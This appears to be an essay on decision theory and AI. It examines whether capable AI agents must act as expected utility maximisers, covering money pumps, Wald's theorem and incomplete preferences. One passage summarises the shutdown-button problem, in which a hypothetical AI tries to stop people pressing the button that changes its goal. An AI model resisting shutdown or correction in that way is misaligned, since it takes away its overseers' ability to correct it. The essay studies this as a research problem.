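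Seven conditions must hold for the standard method of proof to support the chosen allocation in a way that institutions can verify. Three of them replace the assumption of fixed preferences. First, a stable rule must select the relevant preference relation. Second, between the transfers and the trading, no agent may manipulate another's preferences in a way that upsets the allocation and that the market hasn't priced. Third, any relevant self-modification must either have a price or be governed by institutional rules. When each agent has one fixed preference relation and the other complications are also absent, the result reduces to the classical theorem.

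Perrier's reasons for expecting superintelligent agents to have such preferences are more tentative. They include that large neural networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap, and that advanced systems may consist of many interacting subagents. Perrier grants that overlapping features differ from context-dependent preferences, and that an agent whose choices vary with context may still have a single underlying preference relation.

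## The case that advanced AI will act as an expected utility maximiser

The coherence argument is the main reason to share Parkes and Wellman's expectation that machines will fit the economists' model better than people do. Roughly, an agent whose behaviour no utility function describes will sometimes give up resources and get nothing in return, and a capable enough agent would notice this and stop. Capable agents would then end up acting as expected utility maximisers, whatever their aims and however their developers built them.

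### From axioms to losses

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives no reason to expect a machine to obey its axioms. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) thought it hard to argue that an AI that had developed in some complicated way would happen to satisfy a particular list of axioms. He found it much more convincing to argue that breaking them wastes resources. Almost any aim takes space, time, matter and energy to achieve, so he looked for "vulnerabilities", dispositions that use up these resources without benefit by the agent's own standards. He claimed that an agent without vulnerabilities must act as a rational economic agent, with a utility function for its preferences and a probability distribution for its beliefs.

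One of his examples was a bird that saw its reflection in a shiny car bumper, took it for a rival and flew at it for hours, every day for a month. Natural selection would have removed the habit if such bumpers had been common while the species evolved, but it corrects only the mistakes that animals actually make. Omohundro added in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that competitors in a market have a similar limitation, because they can exploit only the weaknesses they have found. A system that could inspect and rewrite itself could look for every situation in which it would waste resources, including ones that had never arisen. It would have a reason to remove each weakness, provided the repair didn't use too many resources.

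Omohundro also expected such a system to write down its utility function, because later versions of the system will also modify themselves and can serve its present goals only if those goals are clear. For example, a system that has the goal of winning at both chess and checkers has to settle how much each game counts. His prediction is stronger than the usual claim that the agent will choose as if it had a utility function.

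Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, makes only the weaker claim that if an agent isn't defeating its own aims in a certain way, an observer can view it as having a corresponding kind of consistency. He grants that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. But people might be unable to find a superintelligent agent's remaining mistakes, in which case it would look consistent to them.

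Together, the two versions give the following argument:

1. An advanced agent will have aims that it can achieve better with more of some resource, such as time, energy or money.
2. Such an agent will change itself, if necessary, so that it avoids every dominated strategy that people could identify.
3. If people can't describe an agent's choices as maximising expected utility, there is some situation in which it would follow a dominated strategy that they could identify.
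4. Therefore, people will be able to describe an advanced agent's choices as maximising expected utility.

Premise 2 is a prediction about what agents will become, and no theorem about preferences can establish it. *AI prediction case study 5* notes that even if others could exploit an agent, it doesn't directly follow that the agent will be driven to become an expected utility maximiser.

Premise 3 also needs more than a representation theorem. The expected utility theorem only connects a list of axioms to a function, although Omohundro described it in his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007) as if it were itself about losing resources. Showing that an agent that breaks the axioms will lose something takes a separate argument, usually a money pump. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley points out that money pumps rest on substantive assumptions, and he rejects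 premise 3 because an agent with preferential gaps may be able to avoid every dominated strategy.

### Three pennies for a bowl of soup

Take the agent that prefers curry to pasta, pasta to soup and soup to curry, and suppose it will pay a penny to swap any of these dishes for one it prefers. It starts with a bowl of soup. A trader offers it pasta for the soup and a penny, then curry for the pasta and a penny, then soup for the curry and a penny. The agent accepts all three offers. It now has the soup it started with and three pennies fewer, and the trader can repeat the same offers.

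The agent has followed a dominated strategy, because it could have refused every offer and kept both the soup and the pennies. It doesn't matter that the trader is now three pennies richer. Yudkowsky suggests thinking of each penny as time that the agent spent moving food around, which nobody gets back.

The money-pump argument doesn't require the agent's preferences to be worth as much as a penny. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, assumes that any strict preference holds by some margin, so the agent would always pay some price, perhaps a tiny one, to get what it prefers. This assumption seems reasonable because an agent that would give up nothing to get pasta instead of soup hardly prefers pasta.

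The money pump doesn't show which of the three preferences the agent should give up. There are six ways to rank three dishes without ties, and an agent with any of them would be safe from the pump.

### An agent that looks ahead

The agent in this example treated each offer as if it were the last. The standard money pump doesn't work on an agent that knows all the offers in advance, but Gustafsson thinks a convincing one must, because an agent can lose money to a better-informed trader without being irrational.

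An agent that knows the schedule can reason backwards from the end. At the third offer, it would swap curry for soup. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending up with soup, while refusing it means keeping the pasta, so the agent would refuse because it prefers pasta to soup. It also prefers pasta for a penny to its original soup, so it accepts the first offer and stops there, having paid a penny for something it wanted. If the trader had planned a fourth offer, of pasta for soup, the same reasoning would have led the agent to refuse the first trade.

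The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz answered this objection with a more persistent trader, who repeats any offer the agent refuses. In Gustafsson's presentation, the agent starts with curry and gets exactly three offers. Each time, the trader offers soup in exchange for curry, pasta for soup, or curry for pasta plus a penny, depending on what the agent has.

The agent will accept the third offer whatever dish it has by then, because the trader always offers one the agent prefers. If the agent has soup at the second offer, accepting means that it ends up with curry and pays a penny, while refusing means that it ends up with pasta. It prefers the curry even at that price, so it would accept. If it still has curry at the second offer, it would also accept, because accepting leads to pasta, which it prefers to the soup it would end up with by refusing. At the first offer, accepting therefore leads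 to curry minus a penny and refusing leads to pasta, so the agent accepts and ends up paying a penny for the curry it already had.

A weak point in this reasoning is the agent's assumption that it would choose sensibly after refusing the first offer, even though refusing would itself have been a mistake. An agent that expected one mistake to lead to others might calculate differently and escape.

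Gustafsson therefore favours a pump in which the trader asks for the penny first. The agent again starts with curry. The trader offers to leave it alone with its curry for a penny. If it refuses, the trader will offer pasta for the curry, and if it refuses that, soup for the curry. Accepting any offer ends the series. The agent would take the soup at the last offer, because it prefers soup to curry. It would take the pasta at the second, because refusing leads to soup. Its choice at the first offer is therefore between curry minus a penny and pasta, so it pays the penny.

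Here every choice that the agent's reasoning recommends ends the series at once, so Gustafsson can defend the result without assuming anything about what the agent would do after a mistake. If adding the same bonus to every option never changes the agent's preferences, a longer series of the same kind makes the agent pay over a million dollars to keep what it already had. The design also works for cycles of any length.

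### Ways of escaping the pump

An agent might protect itself by refusing any move that could lead to a result it wouldn't pick from the full range of results. It would never pick curry minus a penny when plain curry was available, so under this rule it would refuse the trader's opening offer. Gustafsson replies that his defence of the upfront pump applies to this agent too. He also builds a pump out of gambles in which both opening moves lead to results the agent wouldn't pick, so the rule gives no guidance and the agent pays.

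An agent could also decide at the start to refuse every offer, and keep to that plan even when it would prefer the dish on offer. This would work, but it violates Gustafsson's assumption that only the options still open should affect a choice. He argues against such resolute agents, but an engineer could presumably build one. But its cyclic preferences would no longer control what it did, since throughout the series it would act like an agent that simply likes curry best.

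The agent might instead say that having curry minus a penny when it could have kept its curry for free is a different and worse outcome than just having curry minus a penny. But if agents could distinguish outcomes as finely as they liked, every sequence of choices would be consistent. Gustafsson therefore counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference, and he argues that it is not rational to care about this one.

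His conclusion is about rationality, and he holds that whether an agent is rational can't depend on what situations it meets, so it makes no difference to him if no such trader ever appears. He says explicitly that he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. But a prediction about AI systems does depend on whether such traders appear, because an agent with cyclic preferences that never meets a trader who can exploit them loses nothing and has no outside pressure to change. Omohundro's self-inspecting system wouldn't need to meet one, because it would look for weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited, but it would have to judge the search worthwhile.

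### Are some cycles reasonable?

Few people would defend cyclic preferences between dinners, but some philosophers think other cycles are harder to dismiss. Gustafsson gives the example of someone who can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who takes the cup with less sugar whenever two cups taste the same. They can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefer the sweeter cup. So they prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one, and they have a sensible reason for each preference.

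The philosopher Larry Temkin has described "spectrum" cases with the same structure and much higher stakes. Suppose that a person with an enormously long life must suffer either a year of torture or three years of pain that is 30% less intense. The single year seems better. Three years at that intensity seem better than nine years of pain that is milder by another 30%, and so on. After fifteen such steps, the pain has less than half a percent of its original intensity but lasts over fourteen million years. Many people would choose this faint ache over a year of torture, which completes the cycle. Temkin takes such cases as serious evidence that "better than" may not be transitive. He suggests that different considerations matter in different comparisons, with duration mattering most when two pains are nearly as bad as each other and intensity mattering most when one is torture and the other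 is barely noticeable.

The money pump applies to this cycle as it does to the dishes. A person who acted on all sixteen judgements would pay to keep an option they could have kept for free. They can avoid this consistently, but only by giving up at least one judgement. If they measure the badness of a pain as its intensity times its duration, each step makes things 2.1 times as bad, and the endless ache is about 68,000 times as bad as the torture. If they think instead that no amount of faint aching can be as bad as a year of torture, they must reverse their judgement at some step. People have little experience of million-year aches, so it wouldn't be surprising if one of their judgements about them were wrong.

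The coffee drinker also has a way out. Gustafsson observes that although cups with one and two lumps taste the same, the drinker can tell them apart indirectly, because the cup with one lump tastes different from a cup with three and the cup with two doesn't. Each extra lump therefore affects the taste, so the drinker no longer has reason to ignore taste when comparing cups that differ by one lump.

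In other cases the cycle disappears when we describe the options properly. Gustafsson imagines someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because it would be cowardly to turn the mountains down. Here "staying at home" covers two different outcomes, one cowardly and one not, so the preferences are transitive.

Temkin could reply that a money pump shows only that agents lose out by acting on these judgements, not that the judgements are false. This may be right, but it doesn't support the expectation that advanced AI will have cyclic preferences, because the coherence argument is about how agents will choose. An agent could agree with Temkin about what is better than what and still adopt a consistent policy for choosing, because otherwise it would lose something it wants.

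### One price for a life

Cyclic preferences are an obvious defect, but an agent can also waste resources in a way that is hard to see in any single choice. Suppose a hospital pays £1 million for a transplant that saves one life, and refuses to pay £50,000 for a treatment that would save another. If it had refused the transplant and paid for the treatment, it would have saved as many lives and had £950,000 left. If twenty such treatments were available, it could have saved twenty lives for the same £1 million.

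Yudkowsky bases a similar example on an experiment in which most participants were angry with a fictional hospital administrator for even considering whether to spend $1 million on a child's liver transplant or on the hospital's other needs. An administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible will still act as though a life had a price, even though many people feel that nobody should put a price on one.

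If the hospital pays more per life saved for one treatment than it would have paid for another that it refuses, it can save more lives by moving money from the first to the second. If no such improvement is possible, the most it pays per life is no higher than the least it refuses to pay, and any price between the two describes its decisions. For example, if it funds everything that costs less than £500,000 per life and refuses everything that costs more than £600,000, we can say that it values a life at £510,000 or at £590,000, even if the administrator has no figure in mind.

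This reasoning is exact only when each treatment is small compared with the budget. A hospital with £4 million left can't buy a £5 million programme that saves 15 lives, so it may rightly spend the money on one that saves 8, even though this costs more per life.

The argument also works for an agent with several aims. Yudkowsky's example is Alice, who has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, a net loss of 3 apples, because she gave four apples for each orange she bought and got only two or three for each orange she sold. The same reasoning applies to a hospital. It may value saving a ten-year-old more than saving a seventy-year-old, but if its departments trade one against the other at different rates, it could save more patients of one age without saving fewer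 of the other.

Omohundro applied a similar principle to the design of machines. Suppose an engineer has a fixed amount of memory to divide between two programs and wants to minimise their total running time. At the best division, a little more memory would speed up each program by the same amount, since otherwise moving some from one to the other would reduce the total. He thought the same rule governs the size of a body's heart relative to its lungs, and that a self-improving system would apply it to all its parts.

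The efficiency argument gives a consistent rate of exchange only among choices that draw on the same resources. If the hospital can't move money between years, it can value a life at £500,000 this year and £2 million next year without wasting anything. The argument also leaves out uncertainty, because it assumes the hospital knows how many lives each treatment will save.

### Losing with bad probabilities

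Yudkowsky extends the argument to uncertainty by showing how an agent can lose if it weights outcomes by numbers that don't behave like probabilities. Suppose an agent weights heads by 0.6 and tails by 0.7. Someone offers it 0.8 apples if a coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. The agent values this offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it accepts and is certain to lose a fifth of an apple. If its weights instead add up to 0.9, it will refuse to exchange an apple for a guaranteed 1.1 apples, because it values the 1.1 apples at only 0.99.

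He also describes a money pump for agents that violate independence, using a version of Allais's gambles. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin toss that leaves the agent with nothing half the time. Suppose a switch determines which gamble the agent gets if it wins the toss, and is set to the $1 million gamble. Before the toss, the agent pays a penny to change it to the $5 million gamble. If the agent wins the toss, it pays another penny to change the switch back.

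An agent that looked ahead would know that it was going to change the switch back, so it would not pay the first penny. Like the simple pump for cyclic preferences, this one needs a better design to exploit an agent that plans. Gustafsson believes that there are convincing money pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but only an argument that is almost a money pump against agents that violate continuity.

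### The complete class theorem

Yudkowsky doesn't think these examples prove the case for expected utility. He writes that "the real argument" is the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know how to reduce the theorem to a simple demonstration, but two possible states of the world are enough to show the main idea.

With the first set of scores in the umbrella example, taking the umbrella scores 5 whether or not it rains, and leaving it scores 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. Suppose the walker could also take a hat, which scores 2 if it rains and 7 if it doesn't. Neither of the other options beats the hat in both cases. But the walker could take the umbrella with probability 40% and otherwise take nothing. This scores 2 on average if it rains, the same as the hat, and 8 if it doesn't, so it dominates the hat.

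The hat is also never the best choice for an expected utility maximiser, whatever the chance of rain. If that chance is p, the hat has an expected score of 7 − 5p, the umbrella has 5, and going without has 10 − 10p. The hat does at least as well as the umbrella only if p is at most 0.4, and at least as well as going without only if p is at least 0.6.

A better hat might score 4 if it rains and 8 if it doesn't. No other option dominates this hat, and neither does a random choice among the other options. It has the highest expected score whenever the chance of rain is between 1/3 and 3/4.

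By Wald's theorem, if there are finitely many states, the agent can score each outcome, and it can randomise between its options, then every undominated option maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the states. The reason is the same as in the hospital example. We can plot each option as a point, with its score in rain on one axis and its score in dry weather on the other. Together with the random mixtures, these points form a region without dents, so through any undominated point on its edge we can draw a straight line with the whole region on one side. The slope of the line is a rate of exchange between the two scores, which gives each a relative weight. If we scale these weights to add up to one, they are probabilities.

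The theorem also covers agents that learn something before they choose. Suppose a forecaster predicts rain on 80% of the days when it rains and on 20% of the days when it doesn't. A walker who takes the umbrella only when the forecast is for rain averages 4 if it rains and 9 if it doesn't. One who takes it only when the forecast is for dry weather averages 1 and 6, which is worse in both states. A walker who starts with any probability of rain between 20% and 80%, and updates it on the forecast by Bayes' rule, would choose the first policy, while no starting probability leads to the second.

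Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed independence to show that an agent averages utilities, and Savage needed the sure-thing principle. Wald's theorem does not assume independence. It derives both the probabilities and the averaging across states from the requirement that the agent not choose a dominated option. However, when the walker judges a random choice between taking the umbrella and going without by its average score, they are already applying expected utility to chances they know. The theorem doesn't need this step if the agent can divide its resources between options, as an investor can, and do at least as well in each state as the average of the two.

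The theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences within each state. The walker could score the outcomes only because they could rank getting wet, carrying an umbrella and having free hands. If they had a preferential gap between getting wet and carrying an umbrella, they would have no scores to plot. The theorem can therefore support independence, but not completeness or transitivity. The coherence argument can use the money pumps to support transitivity, but it needs something else to support completeness.

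John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, considers results like Wald's the core of the case, and thinks critics who focus on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem are attacking an incomplete version of it. Wald's theorem starts from how well an agent does in each possible world, which matters more directly to an agent trying to succeed. It also derives the probabilities instead of taking them as given.

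Wentworth argues that such a result is informative only if the scores measure something we already have reason to care about, such as money or energy, because we can make any system look undominated by inventing scores to suit it. He also grants that none of the classic theorems shows that powerful agents maximise expected utility, because nobody has yet given a satisfactory mathematical definition of "powerful". Real agents will avoid dominated strategies only approximately, and in 2024 he knew of no theorem about such agents.

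### Utility functions as physics exercises

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still use utility functions to reason about superintelligent agents, but they don't claim that developers will find a utility function inside a real system. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the book's online supplement, they describe an AI that maximises one utility function, U1, unless someone presses a button that makes it maximise another, U2. The future scores higher on U1 if nobody presses the button, so the AI will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. They and their colleagues held workshops to find a design without this problem, but nobody found a good one.

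They compare this puzzle to a physics exercise about a perfect sphere rolling down a perfectly smooth slope. A student who can't solve the exercise will have even more trouble with a real ball, and they expect researchers who can't make the simple AI accept correction to have even more trouble with a real AI. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025), a post that reprints parts of the supplement, says an earlier draft described the technical intuitions from this work as the real reason they were so confident that the problem is hard.

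The comparison with idealised models in physics is fair if real agents differ from expected utility maximisers roughly as real balls differ from perfect spheres. Physicists can measure friction and know when it is small enough to ignore. For AI, the coherence argument is supposed to provide similar assurance by showing that agents get closer to the ideal as they become more capable. But if some capable agents can violate the axioms without losing anything, a design that is impossible for an expected utility maximiser may still be possible for them.

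## The case that rational agents can have incomplete preferences

Thornley rejects the coherence argument because he thinks a capable agent could violate the completeness axiom without ever following a dominated strategy. The agent would have preferential gaps and would handle them carefully. If he is right, such an agent could become as capable as we like without becoming an expected utility maximiser.

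### Telling a gap from a tie

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley describes an agent that can have either a Fabergé egg or its long-lost wedding album and prefers neither to the other. If the agent were choosing between two pots of ten one-dollar bills, adding an eleventh bill to one pot would make it prefer that pot, so it would pass Savage's test for indifference. Adding a dollar to the egg or the album, or taking one away, may not create a preference. In that case, the agent has a preferential gap between the egg and the album.

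An agent can be forced to choose between two options without preferring one or being indifferent between them. If it flips a coin between the egg and the album, we learn only that it prefers neither. Offering it other pairs tells us more. If it also flips a coin between the album and the egg with a dollar, yet always takes the egg with a dollar over the plain egg, no utility function fits its choices, because the album would need the same number as each egg, and the two eggs need different numbers.

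Strictly, this pattern shows only that either completeness or transitivity fails. An agent could be indifferent between the album and each egg while preferring one egg to the other, and its preferences would then be complete but not transitive. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) identify exactly when such cases reveal incompleteness. They conclude that the cases need not pose a problem for rational choice, and arguably do so only if the preferences are complete.

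### The older case for gaps

Economists doubted completeness long before anyone applied it to AI. Robert Aumann argued in 1962 that it was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, even as a standard for rational agents. It requires preferences over choices that an agent will never face, and over others so complicated that the agent may be unable to reach an honest judgement.

Gustafsson answers part of this in *Money-Pump Arguments*. A calculator doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers, but it can work out any sum when someone asks. Likewise, an agent could have complete preferences without storing a verdict on every pair of options, as long as it would reach one if it compared them. This deals with the number of comparisons, but the agent may be unable to reach a verdict on some pairs even after comparing them.

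*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) gives a typical example of apparently incomplete preferences. Patricia can become an artist, with creative freedom and no boss, or a banker, with financial security and regular travel. Neither life seems better for her, and adding $1,000 to one of the salaries wouldn't make that life the better one. This judgement seems to hold even if we specify both lives in full detail, so it doesn't seem to depend on Patricia not knowing how the two careers would go. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang both defended the possibility of such cases. Chang holds that the options are comparable by a fourth relation, being "on a par", but completeness still fails on her view because it allows only better, worse and equally good.

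### Several utility functions at once

Aumann proved that, under suitable conditions, an agent with incomplete preferences still has a limited kind of utility function. If the agent prefers one option to another, the function gives the preferred option a higher number. But it also gives different numbers to some options the agent has no preference between, so we can't recover the agent's preferences from it.

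Economists now usually represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions. The agent considers X at least as good as Y when every function in the set gives X at least as high an expected utility. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that preferences over lotteries have such a representation if they satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms other than completeness, given a suitable form of continuity.

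Suppose one function gives more weight to market value and another to sentiment:

| | Egg | Egg minus a dollar | Album |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Sentiment | 3 | 2 | 8 |

Both functions rank the egg above the egg minus a dollar, so the agent prefers the egg. One function ranks the album above both eggs and the other ranks it below both, so the agent has a gap between the album and each egg. If each added dollar raises both scores by one point, the agent will prefer the egg to the album once the egg comes with at least five dollars, and the album to the egg once the album comes with at least six.

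Oddly, an agent in this model can prefer a gamble to an item without preferring any of the gamble's possible prizes to that item. Suppose the agent owns a watch that scores 6 for market value and 5 for sentiment, and it has a gap between the watch and the egg and another between the watch and the album. A coin toss between the egg and the album scores 7 for market value and 5.5 for sentiment on average, so the agent prefers the toss to the watch.

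Many people would find this hard to accept, because it violates Negative Dominance, the principle that one lottery can be better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) proves that, given some natural constraints on incomplete preferences, this principle conflicts with the independence axiom. It also shows that the principle is consistent with a weakened form of independence.

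Tarsney and colleagues turn the conflict into an argument against incomparability. Suppose a coin toss will settle the careers of two people. Under the first plan, one becomes an artist and the other a banker, and the coin decides which. Under the second, both become bankers if the coin lands tails, and if it lands heads both become artists, slightly better off than the artist in the first plan. Each person has an even chance of either career under both plans, so the second seems better for everyone. Yet if the two careers are incomparable, no outcome of the second plan seems better than any outcome of the first, and by Negative Dominance the second plan then can't be better.

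They think a defender of incomplete preferences would do best to give up Negative Dominance. An agent with a set of utility functions already violates it, and need not lose anything by doing so. If the agent owns the watch and pays a penny to swap it for the coin toss, it ends up with the egg or the album. Even counting the lost penny, it doesn't prefer the watch to either.

### What the cited theorems prove

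Writers on AI have often said that "coherence theorems" rule out agents with incomplete preferences. Their argument depends on the claim that any agent that can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow a dominated strategy. Thornley reviews the results they cite and finds that none establishes this claim.

Completeness is an axiom in the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey, whose agent ranks propositions instead of lotteries or acts. These theorems imply that an agent with incomplete preferences isn't an expected utility maximiser, but not that it will incur losses as a result.

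Dutch book arguments do involve losses, but they concern only beliefs. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent will accept and that together guarantee it a loss, like the bets accepted by Yudkowsky's agent with bad probabilities. Such a set exists if an agent's degrees of belief violate the laws of probability, and a related argument covers agents that don't update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent can meet both requirements and still have a gap between an egg and an album. Cox's theorem, by the physicist Richard Cox, also concerns only beliefs. It shows that degrees of belief behave like probabilities if they satisfy certain axioms.

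The complete class theorem connects dominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes complete preferences within each state. Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities alone. According to Thornley, Omohundro wrongly treats every transitive ranking as complete, and so assumes completeness, the axiom that most needs defending.

Several readers thought the essay's title was misleading. They use "coherence theorem" loosely, for any proof that agents who follow certain principles will have some property, which obviously includes von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. One reader compared the essay to a post called "There are no voting impossibility theorems" that merely disputed the assumptions of such theorems. Another critic offered a small theorem about an agent that has a price for moving from any possible world to any other. If no trader can profit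 by moving the agent through a series of worlds and back to the first, its preferences can't be cyclic. The critic acknowledged that this theorem assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every pair of worlds.

Thornley replied that readers may define "coherence theorem" as they like, but that no definition makes the coherence argument work. On a broad definition, coherence theorems exist, but they don't show that every agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. This seems right, so the dispute about the title is unimportant.

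One reader, who found completeness quite reasonable, raised a more substantial challenge by asking for a realistic example of a powerful, useful system without complete preferences. Others suggested a system that learns human values, including the gaps in them, and one that takes a default action whenever it recognises that a situation is unlike its training. Both designs are possible, but that doesn't show that developers will build them.

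### From the egg to the album and back

Without a theorem, the case for completeness rests on money pumps. In the simplest one, the agent starts with the egg, A. A trader offers it the album, B, in exchange, and then offers the egg minus a dollar, A−, for the album. The agent has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−, so it might accept both offers. It would then have A− when it could have kept A.

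Thornley observes that the agent doesn't have to do this. It can keep the egg, or trade it for the album and stop there, without acting against any preference. He suggests a general policy of never choosing an option that the agent strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this policy and trades the egg for the album will then refuse the egg minus a dollar.

He also argues that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last one. Suppose the agent can either take X now or go on to a choice between Y and Z. If it preferred X to both Y and Z, it would take X. So if it goes on, at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X by its preferences.

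Suppose the agent does prefer X to Y. The policy then rules out Y and requires Z. This would go against a preference only if the agent preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer X to Z, and would never have gone on to choose between Y and Z. The same reasoning applies to longer series of choices.

The policy requires the agent to remember the options it has turned down. One reader asked whether the agent might get better results by using that memory for something else. This would matter most for an agent that makes many small choices, though it could save memory by storing only the best options it has refused.

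### Gustafsson's assumption about past options

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson tries to build a pump that is harder for the agent to escape. He again assumes that only the options still open should matter. Once the agent has the album, it can no longer keep the egg for free, so that option shouldn't affect its choice. Since it doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar, it can rationally make that trade.

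But an agent that makes both trades ends up with something worse than what it had, so Gustafsson concludes that one of the trades must be irrational, and that it must be the first because it can't be the second. He adds that the rationality of a choice can't depend on what the agent will do later. Giving up the egg is therefore irrational even if the agent would have kept the album.

This gives the agent a rule of caution, and his forcing pump exploits that rule. The agent starts with the egg and gets up to four offers, and accepting one ends the series:

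1. Keep the egg and pay one dollar.
2. Keep the egg and pay two dollars.
3. Exchange the egg for the album.
4. Exchange the egg for the album minus a dollar.

If the agent refuses every offer, it keeps the egg for free. At the last offer, it has a gap between the egg and the album minus a dollar, so it might choose either. At the third offer, its caution leads it to take the album, because going on could leave it with the album minus a dollar and could not lead to anything it prefers to the album. The second offer is therefore a choice between the egg minus two dollars and the album, and the agent might choose either. At the first offer, going on could leave it with the egg minus two dollars and could not lead to anything it prefers to the egg minus one dollar, so it pays a dollar for an egg it already had.

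An agent with Thornley's policy won't take the album minus a dollar at the last offer, because by then it has already turned down the album. It knows this in advance, so it has no reason for caution. It can refuse every offer and keep the egg, or stop at the third and take the album, and either way it pays nothing.

Gustafsson considers a similar approach, in which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. He grants that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required agents to do this, but he rejects the requirement because he sees nothing irrational about departing from a plan that the agent doesn't prefer to follow.

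Even if he is right about rationality, a prediction about AI has to assume that advanced agents won't in fact let options they have turned down affect their choices. An agent could follow Thornley's policy even if rationality doesn't require it. The policy is also easier to defend than the resolute plan that protected the agent with cyclic preferences, because that plan sometimes required the agent to refuse a dish it preferred.

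### An agent that completes its own preferences

An agent might do better without gaps in its preferences, even if they never force it into a loss. Wentworth once believed that agents with gaps could avoid every dominated strategy, but Nate Soares convinced him otherwise. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that an agent with gaps has a reason to commit itself to more complete preferences.

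Their example is two people, David and John, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. David gives mushroom a score of 1, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3. John gives anchovy 1, mushroom 2 and pepperoni 3. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the others. They will never swap mushroom for anchovy, because John objects, or anchovy for pepperoni, because David does. They could therefore be stuck with mushroom even when they could have reached pepperoni by swapping first to anchovy.

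Suppose John and David can swap mushroom for anchovy on 30 evenings and anchovy for pepperoni on 90 others. If they refuse every swap, David's total score is 300 and John's is 150. If both give up their vetoes, John's total rises to 300 but David's falls to 270, so David won't agree.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a random contract. John gives up his veto for certain, and a draw made when they sign gives David a one-in-three chance of losing his. On average, 30 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 30 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni, so the expected number of anchovy pizzas is still 90 and the net effect is to turn 30 mushroom pizzas into pepperoni. David's expected total is now 330 and John's is 180.

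They claim that such a contract can improve things whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of these and a third. If no three options fit this pattern, we can treat every remaining gap as a tie, and a utility function describes the agent. They conclude that an agent with gaps will tend to bind or modify itself until it maximises utility. They present the argument as an intuitive sketch and list several weaknesses. For instance, in the argument David and John must agree about which offers are likely, and they plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

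Thornley thinks the last point is decisive. An agent that plans ahead can see that anchovy leads to pepperoni and make both swaps without a contract. An agent that doesn't plan ahead won't notice that it missed the pepperoni, so it has no reason to change. A designer who plans ahead might still complete the preferences of an agent that doesn't, but Thornley argues this helps only if the designer knows something about the offers to come.

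Suppose the agent is equally likely to face either of two situations. In one, taking the album leads to an offer of the egg plus a dollar. In the other, taking the egg leads to an offer of the album plus a dollar. An agent that doesn't look ahead misses the extra dollar if it takes the egg in the first situation or the album in the second. If it takes the egg with probability p, its chance of missing the dollar is ½p + ½(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is, so the designer can't reduce that chance by making the agent always choose the egg or always choose the album.

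### Petersen's result

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) replaces these examples with general proofs. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Under his rule, the agent chooses any plan acceptable to it now that is not strictly worse than a plan it could have followed earlier. The rule only decides between plans that the agent is indifferent between or does not rank, so the agent never has to choose against its preferences.

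Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule is invulnerable if it knows what choices are coming. With backward induction, the result extends to uncertain events, even when their probabilities depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. So an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid dominated strategies, at least if it can represent the choices ahead of it.

A remaining worry is that the rule gradually removes the gaps in the agent's preferences. An agent that has given up the egg for the album will refuse the egg minus a dollar from then on, just as if it preferred the album. One of Thornley's readers suggested that after enough choices such an agent would look as if its preferences were complete, an effect Petersen calls trammelling.

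Petersen argues that trammelling isn't a real problem for an agent that knows what choices are coming. A mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water might arbitrarily set off towards the hay. Once it is walking, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred the hay all along.

The case is harder when the agent meets choices it had never considered. Petersen proves that no trammelling occurs if these choices involve only outcomes that were already available. New outcomes can cause some trammelling, but the agent still chooses arbitrarily among mutually incomparable outcomes as long as it prefers no other outcome to any of them.

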